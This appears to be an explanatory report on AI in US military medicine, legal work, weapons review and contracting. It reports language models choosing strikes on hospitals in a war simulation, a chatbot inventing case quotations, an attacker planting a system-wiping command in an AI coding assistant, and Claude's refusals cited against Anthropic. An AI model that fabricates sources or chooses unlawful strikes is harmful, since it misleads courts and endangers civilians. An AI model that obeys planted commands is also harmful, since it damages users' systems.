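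An AI-drafted clinical note can include something the patient never said or omit something he did. If a pilot mentions that his headaches stopped a year ago and the draft lists headaches without saying they stopped, he could lose permission to fly. If the draft omits a brief mention of chest pain, the note still looks complete, so the next doctor won't know anything is missing.

Checking the draft also takes some of the time the tool saves. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, normally spends six minutes on each note and needs two minutes to check a draft. The tool saves her 80 minutes a day. She could save another 40 by signing without reading, and on a busy day that will be tempting. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error, signing without reading would put about two such errors into patients' records every five-day week.

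An online article, *A researcher talked a clinical AI out of its own rules*, reports that a Pentagon exercise found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases in models for summarising clinical notes, over a year before the first scribe went into use. The article is a weak source, and its count doesn't give an error rate without the number of summaries the testers examined. The agency could measure the error rate fairly cheaply by having clinicians compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

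### The clinician's responsibility

According to the FDA documents, APPRAISE-HRI is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment", and medics are expected to receive training before they first use it. A medic who left behind a man with a rigid belly solely because the app showed level I would be using it in a way the FDA didn't clear. The Pentagon's general ethical principles for AI apply to such tools, but its directive on autonomous weapons doesn't.

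Software can't hold a medical licence, so the clinician remains professionally answerable for the care she gives and the notes she signs. Her superiors can review her decisions and restrict her practice. They would normally ask what a competent clinician with the same training would have done in the same conditions, and conditions at an aid station under fire are very different from those in a clinic at home. A medic who overrides the software's recommendation and records why is in a better position in such a review than one who follows it without examining the patient.

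In the United States, a military clinician is much less likely to have to pay compensation personally, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant in a malpractice case. Retired soldiers and soldiers' families can sue the government. Serving soldiers mostly can't, because in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court barred them from suing over injuries connected with their service. Since a 2019 change in the law, they can file a malpractice claim with the Pentagon over care in a military hospital or clinic. These claims don't cover treatment by a medic in the field, where soldiers would be most likely to depend on a bleeding score or a robot's map.

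A patient could also try to sue the company that made a faulty program. A contractor may have a defence if it followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. The Army itself developed APPRAISE-HRI, so an injured soldier might have nobody to sue.

These rules protect clinicians from ruin, but clinicians can still be blamed unfairly. If a clinic uses the time the scribe saves for extra appointments, a doctor may no longer have two minutes to check each draft, yet she will still sign every note. If the clinic kept the original drafts, an inquiry could at least tell which errors she introduced and which she missed.

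## AI in military legal work

A military lawyer is answerable for the documents she signs, even if software drafted them. American military lawyers belong to their service's Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps. They help maintain discipline, advise troops and their families on legal problems, and try to ensure that combat operations are lawful, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026). Chatbots can draft text for nearly all of this work, but each kind of document needs a different check.

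| Work | What software can draft | What the lawyer must check | Who signs or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | A memo or court brief | Every quotation, citation and account of a ruling, against the original | The lawyer who submits it |
| Military justice | A summary or timeline of the evidence | Whether it leaves out anything that helps the accused | The prosecutor signs her filings; a commander or, for serious crimes, a specialist prosecutor decides on charges |
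| Advice on targets | A summary of the intelligence and the expected civilian harm | The age and source of the data, and whether the attack would be lawful | The commander approves the strike; the lawyer answers for her advice |
| Review of a new weapon | A summary of test results and earlier reviews | Whether the tests match the intended use | Usually the service's top lawyer or a delegate |

Summaries of evidence are especially hard to check. Suppose an American prosecutor asks a chatbot to summarise 3,000 text messages in an assault case. The summary lists 40 threats by the accused but leaves out one message in which the victim names a different attacker. The prosecutor has to give the defence evidence that helps the accused, but she could check all 40 threats against the originals without finding that message, so she has to search the rest of the file herself.

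### GenAI.mil and client confidentiality

The Pentagon launched its general chatbot service, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, as Arroyo (2025) reports in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. Hegseth told all staff to use AI every day, while the tool displays a reminder to double-check its output, according to the Department of War. Most of the staff who spoke to DefenseScoop were unsure how far to trust it. AFCEA reported figures from Hegseth showing that more than 1.3 million people had entered over 77 million prompts by June 2026, which is about 59 per person, or a little over two a week. No public figures seem to show how many of these users were lawyers.

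The Pentagon certified GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* made GenAI.mil the service's standard platform. But Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, tells them not to enter personal, health or classified information. Under that guidance, a Marine lawyer could ask GenAI.mil to explain a point of law or outline a motion but couldn't paste in most criminal files, because they contain names and often medical records.

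In *Large Language Models*, the Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda explains why approval for government data isn't enough for a lawyer. The article gives his own view and appeared in the service's legal journal before GenAI.mil existed. Military lawyers must protect government information as a military duty and their clients' secrets as a separate professional duty. Prosecutors and defence lawyers in the same case belong to the same JAG Corps and may use the same chatbot. If a defence lawyer types in her client's weak points, the system must not show them to the prosecutor or use them in its answers to him.

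DeLaCerda notes that civilian legal bodies commonly advise lawyers to find out who can see their prompts and to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential facts. Removing names only partly solves the problem, because other details can identify a person and a chatbot can't draft a useful argument without the facts. He thinks avoiding such tools is the most prudent choice in many cases, but that lawyers who refuse to use them may eventually fail in their duty to represent clients competently.

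Record-keeping rules make confidentiality harder to protect. The Army's chief information officer told Breaking Defense (2025) that using AI doesn't exempt anyone from the rules on keeping records and answering freedom-of-information requests. A defence lawyer's prompts may therefore be kept after she closes the window, and she needs to know who can read the stored copies.

### Real cases, invented quotations

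The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) warns that chatbots can invent data that looks authentic and calls for a robust review process. The best-documented failure in a case involving the Pentagon shows how thorough that review must be.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina publicly reprimanded a civilian Justice Department lawyer who had defended the Pentagon. The plaintiff was challenging a change to the military health programme's medication coverage. By his own account, the lawyer accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked, used AI to catch up, and filed the result without checking the quotations.

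The three appeals court decisions at issue were real, but the brief attributed quotations and rulings to them that they don't contain. One citation referred to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Checking that the cases existed would not have exposed these errors. An experienced colleague could have missed them too, because the court considered the brief's legal arguments valid. The plaintiff pointed out the errors. The lawyer first called them clerical and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him about each one. The Justice Department reportedly fired him the next day.

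No similar case from a military court seems to have become public. On 1 July 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the highest American military court, published a notice, *AI Use in Filings Before the Court*. It reminds lawyers that by signing a filing, they certify that they have reviewed it for truthfulness and accuracy, and that the court may punish them if an AI-generated brief misstates the law. The notice doesn't require lawyers to disclose AI use, though some civilian courts do, according to *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025). Disclosure could help the other side decide which briefs to check closely, but it would be less useful if nearly every brief carried the same statement.

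### How lawyers review a new weapon

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires states to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, but its own policy requires such reviews.

Suppose a company offers the Air Force a small interceptor that rams hostile drones over a base. Its software chooses targets from radar and camera data. A lawyer reviewing the interceptor first decides whether it is a weapon. It is, but a radar that only warns the guards would not be. She then gathers information on how the interceptor works, where the Air Force wants to use it, and what the tests found. She needs engineers to help with this, because the company may advertise "99 per cent accuracy" without explaining what the testers counted as a mistake.

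Next she checks whether any treaty bans this kind of weapon. If the interceptor carried a laser designed to blind people permanently, for example, it would fail the review at this step. She then applies two general rules. The weapon must not by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. Whether the interceptor meets the second rule depends mainly on how reliably its software distinguishes drones from birds, paragliders and light aircraft.

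Finally, she writes her conclusion, which may include conditions, such as a ban on automatic mode near an airfield. A chatbot could draft much of this document from the test reports, but its summary of 12 successful tests might not mention that nobody flew the interceptor in fog.

A legal review applies only to the version of the weapon that testers examined. A rifle stays much the same for decades, but engineers might retrain an interceptor's software every month. Suppose the reviewed version encountered 300 paragliders in tests and attacked none. Engineers then retrain it to catch smaller drones, and the new version attacks 3 out of 300. The lawyer's conclusion about paragliders no longer holds, even though the interceptor looks the same and has the same name.

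Repeating the tests for each version takes a lot of work. As a rule of thumb, statisticians divide three by the number of error-free trials to get the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 trials without an error, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials, and they would have to start again after any update that might change the result.

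Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because the lawyer would be approving behaviour that doesn't exist yet. If the Air Force doesn't freeze the software, she could approve a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. She could also require a new legal review if a version fails or the Air Force changes how it uses the interceptor. That would be faster than reviewing every version, but the tests would cover only the problems someone had thought of.

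### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. It sets a target of completing legal reviews of counter-drone weapons "generally within 10 days after receipt of necessary information", according to a Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. The services must also share completed reviews. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, won't face extensive legal review, ExecutiveGov reports.

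Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, a footnote describes the correction as removing references to a particular deputy general counsel. The 10-day target therefore probably still stands.

The argument for faster legal review is that a base remains exposed while its lawyers deliberate. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Untangling the Spider's Web* suggests that Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, may have marked the start of an era in which cheap drones can cause mass destruction. Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026) reports that Hegseth's memorandum requires officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delay as an operational risk. Suppose each day carries a one-in-500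 chance of a damaging attack that a new weapon would have stopped. The chance of at least one such attack is then about 11 per cent over a 60-day review and 2 per cent over a ten-day review.

Some reviews should also be quick. A net that catches small drones raises few legal questions, and the Army gains little by repeating the Navy's analysis of the same net for the same use.

A lawyer can read a file in ten days but may not have time to get answers to the questions it leaves open. If nobody tested the interceptor near light aircraft, she should be able to say that she hasn't received the "necessary information", so the ten days haven't started. The release doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. If the lawyer decides, the deadline mainly prevents files from sitting unread, but if the office buying the weapon decides, she may have to approve the interceptor without that test.

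The memorandum also makes approving a request easier than refusing one. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and under the corrected version, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Approval also carries risk, since an approved weapon could hit a paraglider, but the published accounts don't mention a similar duty to explain approvals to the task force.

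Lawyers may also now feel less secure about refusing. According to Protect Democracy, the government fired the top Army and Air Force lawyers without giving a reason, and the Pentagon announced plans to move some military lawyers to immigration courts and federal prosecutors' offices. In March 2026, Hegseth also ordered a reassessment of how the services organise their legal work (Department of War, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions*, 2026).

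Staffing affects how thorough a fast review can be. If a review takes one lawyer five working days, and the ten-day target includes seven working days, three lawyers can complete about four reviews in that time. If 12 arrive together, the office has to spend less than two working days of one lawyer's time on each, borrow lawyers or miss the target.

Ten days seems reasonable for a simple device, or one that another service has already reviewed for the same use. It seems less reasonable for a new interceptor that chooses its own targets above an American town. A related rule bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. But after engineers retrain the software, someone has to test it again to find out whether there is a new risk.

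### Language models in a simulated war

A language model could also advise on whether planned attacks are lawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what kinds of target such models choose when they make the decisions themselves instead of advising.

Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Every turn, each country could take three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. He ran 30 simulations per model, ten each for the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

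| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Attacking a civilian hospital is a clear breach of the principle of distinction. A strike on a power station may be lawful, depending on what it powers and who would be harmed. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The region made little difference.

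Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Average expected deaths for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test with only one decision could have missed much of the problem.

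Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. The six countries had up to 252 actions per simulation, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. But the strikes were concentrated in certain simulations. Gemini's 27 came from about five simulations, or between five and six strikes in each. The other two models also averaged roughly five strikes in each simulation where they attacked civilians. The models therefore differed mainly in how many simulations included any civilian strikes.

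These results show that an armed force shouldn't assume that a general-purpose model will keep to the law of war in a long planning exercise, or that one model can replace another without new tests. They don't give an error rate for legal advice, because the models played governments at war. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison.

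Drinkall describes another 2025 test, in which Mavi and colleagues gave models openly unlawful orders and counted their refusals. A model could pass that test and still suggest an unlawful strike that nobody had asked for.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable models. No public test seems to have tried current models on comparable scenarios, so it is unclear whether they would do better. Higher scores in mathematics or coding wouldn't settle this. A legal office could learn more by giving a current model and military lawyers the same 100 strike plans, 30 of them with legal flaws that experts had agreed on, and counting how many flaws each caught and how many lawful plans each rejected.

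### Whether software can judge proportionality

A common view is that software can't judge proportionality because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Written as a formula, an attack would be excessive if

H > k × A

The proportionality rule can be expressed in simplified form as H ≤ kA, where H is the expected number of civilian deaths, A is the military advantage, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. Suppose that destroying a railway bridge would delay an enemy advance by ten days and kill six civilians. If k is 1 death per day of delay, the limit is ten deaths and the attack is allowed. If k is 0.5, the limit is five and the attack is excessive. Software can do this multiplication, but the law doesn't specify a value for k, and data about the bridge can't provide one.

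People compare unlike things, for example when a court decides how much money to award for a lost leg. A government could choose a value for k, and software could then calculate an answer. But that answer would depend on officials' earlier moral judgement, perhaps made without knowing anything about this bridge. A fixed value would also work badly, because a ten-day delay might save a city one week and achieve almost nothing the next. The claim that proportionality can't be computed is therefore slightly too strong, but someone must still make and defend the moral judgement behind the calculation.

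American forces already use numbers to decide who must approve a strike. According to a source Drinkall cites, an urban strike in Afghanistan in 2008 went as high as the Secretary of Defense for approval if it was estimated to kill 35 civilians. Software can easily check whether an estimate reaches such a threshold. But an estimate of 34 does not make a strike permissible, since even two deaths may be excessive if the target has very little military value.

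Software can also help without any value for k. Suppose a planning tool offers three ways to attack the bridge:

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Delay to the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy it at noon | 6 | 10 days |
| Destroy it at night | 1 | 10 days |
| Damage one span at night | 0.2 | 3 days |

The tool can recommend against the noon attack because one of the night attacks achieves the same delay with fewer expected deaths. The lawyer only has to ask whether the commander needs the bridge down before dark. A person has to choose between the two night attacks, because the choice depends on whether seven more days of delay justify 0.8 more expected deaths.

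The lawyer also needs to know the possible outcomes behind each estimate and how likely they are. An expected value of 1 could mean that one night watchman will almost certainly die, or that there is a 5 per cent chance of hitting a train with 20 passengers. In the second case, she could advise the commander to check the timetable. Averages like the ones Drinkall used would hide this difference, because they give a railway station the same value at rush hour and at three in the morning.

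Small Wars Journal accepts that software can model collateral damage but argues that it must never make the final legal judgment on an attack. Software could still prompt the people who make that judgment to re-examine it. For example, if the commander refused a similar strike last month, it could show that case to the lawyer, who could ask what has changed. However, past decisions would show only what the command had been willing to accept, and some may have been unlawful.

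## AI in military contracting, and contracts that set the human role

Contracts determine much of what lawyers, commanders and operators can later find out about a system. For example, a lawyer may need to know whether an interceptor can distinguish drones from paragliders. If the Air Force's contract didn't require tests near light aircraft, the company had little reason to run them. Armed forces can also use AI to write contracts and help choose who wins them.

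### From requirement to award

Suppose an air base wants to buy 40 interceptors. An officer first writes down what the base needs, such as stopping a small drone within two kilometres. A chatbot can tidy the wording, but it may copy a requirement from an older document, for instance that the interceptor must work at sea. That requirement would raise the price and shut out some companies for no reason.

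The next step is market research, where software can search hundreds of company websites and past contracts in minutes. It will tend to find companies with a lot of text online and might miss a small firm that makes a good interceptor but has a poor website, so a buyer should also ask the base's engineers whom they know.

The buyer then issues a solicitation, which describes what the government wants and how it will judge bids. A language model can draft one from earlier examples, and another program can check that the required clauses are included. Checking whether a clause suits the purchase is harder. For example, a standard clause for buying radios may not cover software that the company retrains every month.

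Comparing the bids is probably the riskiest stage to automate. Suppose the solicitation requires that an operator be able to call off an interception until two seconds before impact. Company A writes that its interceptor "will support" this. Company B includes a test report, on page 140 of its bid, in which operators did so in 48 of 50 trials. A program that matches requirements to sentences might mark both bids as compliant. An evaluator who read only the program's summary wouldn't know that only Company B had provided test results.

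After the military awards a contract, software can compare invoices with deliveries and flag late shipments. It won't detect that interceptors fail in rain unless someone gives it reports from the units that use them.

### What only an official can decide

In the United States, a contracting officer holds a written warrant to sign, change and end contracts for the government, often up to a stated value. If a government engineer without a warrant asks a company for an extra sensor, the request doesn't change the contract, and the government may refuse to pay for the sensor. A chatbot has no warrant either, so a company that acted on its instructions would take the same risk.

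Federal law also reserves "inherently governmental" functions for government employees. These include deciding what to buy, voting on which bid should win and awarding the contract. Such decisions commit public money, so the people who make them should answer to the government and follow its conflict-of-interest rules. This restriction was aimed at consultants, who may summarise bids but may not pick the winner. The same division makes sense for software, since using it can create a conflict of interest if its developer is one of the bidders.

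Procurement rules have long required the official who chooses the winner to use independent judgement, even when relying on other people's analysis. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks whether the evaluation was reasonable, followed the published criteria and was adequately documented. An agency would have a weak defence if it could say only that software scored the winner higher, because that gives no reason for the choice.

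Protests give contracting a safeguard that targeting lacks. Company B knows what is on page 140 and has a strong incentive to protest if the evaluators missed it. The people in a wrongly listed building don't know it is on a list, so they can't object before the strike.

An office that wants to verify a vendor's claims about time saved should count delays from protests as well as the hours spent on evaluation. Suppose a tool cuts the evaluation from 30 days to 20 but raises the chance of a protest from 5 to 20 per cent. If a protest holds up the contract for 100 days, the average extra delay is 15 days, which exceeds the 10 days saved.

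### AI-generated code as unverified input

AI may also write some of the interceptor's software. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, encourages this but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. All other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and testing as human-written code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the instruction as suggesting that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

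Someone still has to decide which changes are critical to safety. Suppose an AI tool changes how the interceptor compresses video, which delays the operator's picture by three seconds. A developer might class this as a display change, and a reviewer might pass it because the picture looks fine. But the delay could leave the operator too little time to abort an attack, as with the diving munition. A team could avoid this by treating as critical any change that affects what operators see or how quickly they see it.

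A software lead at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, said that teams reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This is one official's estimate, not a measured rate. It suggests that reviewers aren't simply approving everything, but it doesn't show how many faults remain in the code they keep.

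Reviewing the finished code also can't protect developers from a compromised tool. In July 2025 an attacker tampered with Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant whose extension had more than 964,000 installations, by inserting a command to wipe users' systems. According to War on the Rocks, only a mistake in the attacker's code prevented damage. The Pentagon's instruction partly addresses this risk by limiting developers to tools that have received formal cybersecurity approval. Their suppliers must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data or prompts to train outside models, and must let officials audit how staff use the tools.

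Another paragraph of the instruction, which may matter more for targeting, requires forces to set measurable performance benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in use. The instruction covers nearly all Pentagon software, so this duty seems to apply to the headquarters program that ranks buildings, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover. But the instruction doesn't specify the benchmarks, so a force could measure how often the program recognises a barracks without ever measuring how often analysts catch its mistakes.

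The instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use, and forces can apply for exceptions. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A Pentagon playbook, Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, explains that AI-generated code makes it harder to document where software came from. Without these records, engineers who found a flaw in a coding model couldn't easily identify the weapons that contain its code.

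### Writing control into the contract

In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues that asking whether a human is in the loop distracts from the decisions people make earlier. He wants meaningful human control to guide the Pentagon's targeting policy and thinks people should establish that control at several stages of a system's development and use. The contract is one of the few documents that can bind the company at the earlier stages. For the interceptor, the contract might contain the following terms.

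| Term | What the contract could require | What people could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Test evidence | Results for drones, birds and paragliders, in clear weather and fog, with every failure listed | A commander can avoid conditions that nobody tested |
| Logs | A record of what the operator's screen showed and when she acted | An inquiry can check whether she had time to decide |
| Right to inspect | Access for government testers to the delivered version | Testers can check the company's claims |
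| Update notice | 30 days' warning, with old and new versions run on the same tests | The force can retrain operators or refuse the update |
| Limit on use | No automatic mode within five kilometres of a civilian airfield | Commanders know where they need an operator's approval |

These terms can fail through small omissions. If only the company's software can open the logs, an investigator needs the company's help to investigate the company. Thirty days' notice of an update is of little use if the company can switch off the old version without the buyer's consent. The buyer also needs some leverage, such as the right to hold back a fifth of the price until government testers have confirmed the results.

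The September instruction covers part of this by recommending that contracts for online software include government data rights, export in formats any supplier can use, incident reporting and help with leaving the service. For software purchases generally, it makes two flexible routes the default. In a commercial solutions opening, the government describes a problem and companies propose solutions. "Other transactions" are agreements exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Both can be faster, but fewer standard clauses apply automatically, so officials have to remember to negotiate for the logs and the update notices.

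### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Most of these terms set out what the buyer requires of the seller. In 2026 Anthropic, which sells Claude, instead insisted on limiting what the buyer could do. The clearest record of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any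 lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

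Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, accusing the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made formal determinations under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

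The two sides disagreed about a narrower range of uses than the public argument suggested. American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so under "any lawful use" the Pentagon could have put Claude in one. Anthropic's restriction would have ruled that out, but would still have let Claude recommend targets for a person to approve, as it reportedly did in the war with Iran, even if that person had only seconds to decide.

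The restriction was also hard to enforce. The California court found that it was purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of imposing it, and that the company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic therefore might not have known if a unit had broken the term.

Hegseth's objection to a company veto has some merit. Voters can't remove a supplier's chief executive, and one supplier's restriction no longer applies when the Pentagon buys from another. But Claude could still have been too unreliable for such uses, as Amodei claimed. The Pentagon could have tested that claim and then made the decision itself.

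### Two rulings on two laws

On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the law that lets the Pentagon exclude such risks. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested mainly on distrust of the company. She added that the Pentagon was still free to choose its AI supplier.

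The appeals court in Washington was reviewing the designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

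Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers risks from "any person", so the D.C. Circuit majority didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The majority also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and not because of the company's public statements, although the California judge had found the opposite.

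The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts that the evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers at one government agency. It also included a claim that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms, although Amodei had said the company never objected to particular operations. The California judge had given the refusals less weight because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that this law also requires malicious intent.

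Contract terms could reduce both risks the majority identified, although the majority accepted the Pentagon's position that no less restrictive measure was available. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push software updates. A right to test and refuse updates would limit that ability. Testers could also put 1,000 realistic requests to the model and record every refusal before any unit relied on it. No test covers every request, so some risk of a refusal in battle would remain, as it would with any supplier's language model.

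For now the Washington designation stands, and a permanent injunction blocks the California one. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (as summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

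The ruling may make other suppliers reluctant to insist on their own limits on use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If suppliers do become reluctant, limits will have to come from the Pentagon or Congress.

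### Certification before award

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require evidence that an AI system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The company would also have to deliver a model card, a standard document listing the gaps in the system's training data, the conditions in which it was validated, its known failures and the missions it should not be used for.

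The proposal follows from ARI's view that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Before it awards a contract, the Pentagon can still demand a better screen or a fuller log. Officials told the GAO about mismatches between their AI projects and the Pentagon's principles, which suggests that guidance alone won't secure such features.

The obvious objection to certification is delay, as it was for legal reviews, and Hegseth has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed". Companies also have to pay for certification before they know whether they have won the contract. If five companies bid and each spends $400,000 on full testing, they spend $2 million in total, $1.6 million of it on losing bids. Large contractors can absorb the cost of a losing bid more easily than start-ups can.

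But checking late can also cause delays. If certification adds 60 days to every purchase and prevents a 300-day repair in one purchase out of five, it saves as much time as it adds. Without records of how often the Pentagon has had to repair AI systems after buying them, nobody can tell whether certification would save more time than it adds.

A certificate, like a legal review, covers only the version that testers examined, so the contract would still need update notices and new tests.

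The best compromise is probably for the Pentagon to ask every bidder for a model card based on tests the bidder has already run, and to fully test only the two leading bids. In the example, that would cut the cost of testing from $2 million to $800,000. The Pentagon could skip full tests for software that drafts market research and keep them for systems that select or recommend targets. In an emergency, it could sign the contract before testing, provided the contract barred automatic mode until the interceptor had passed.
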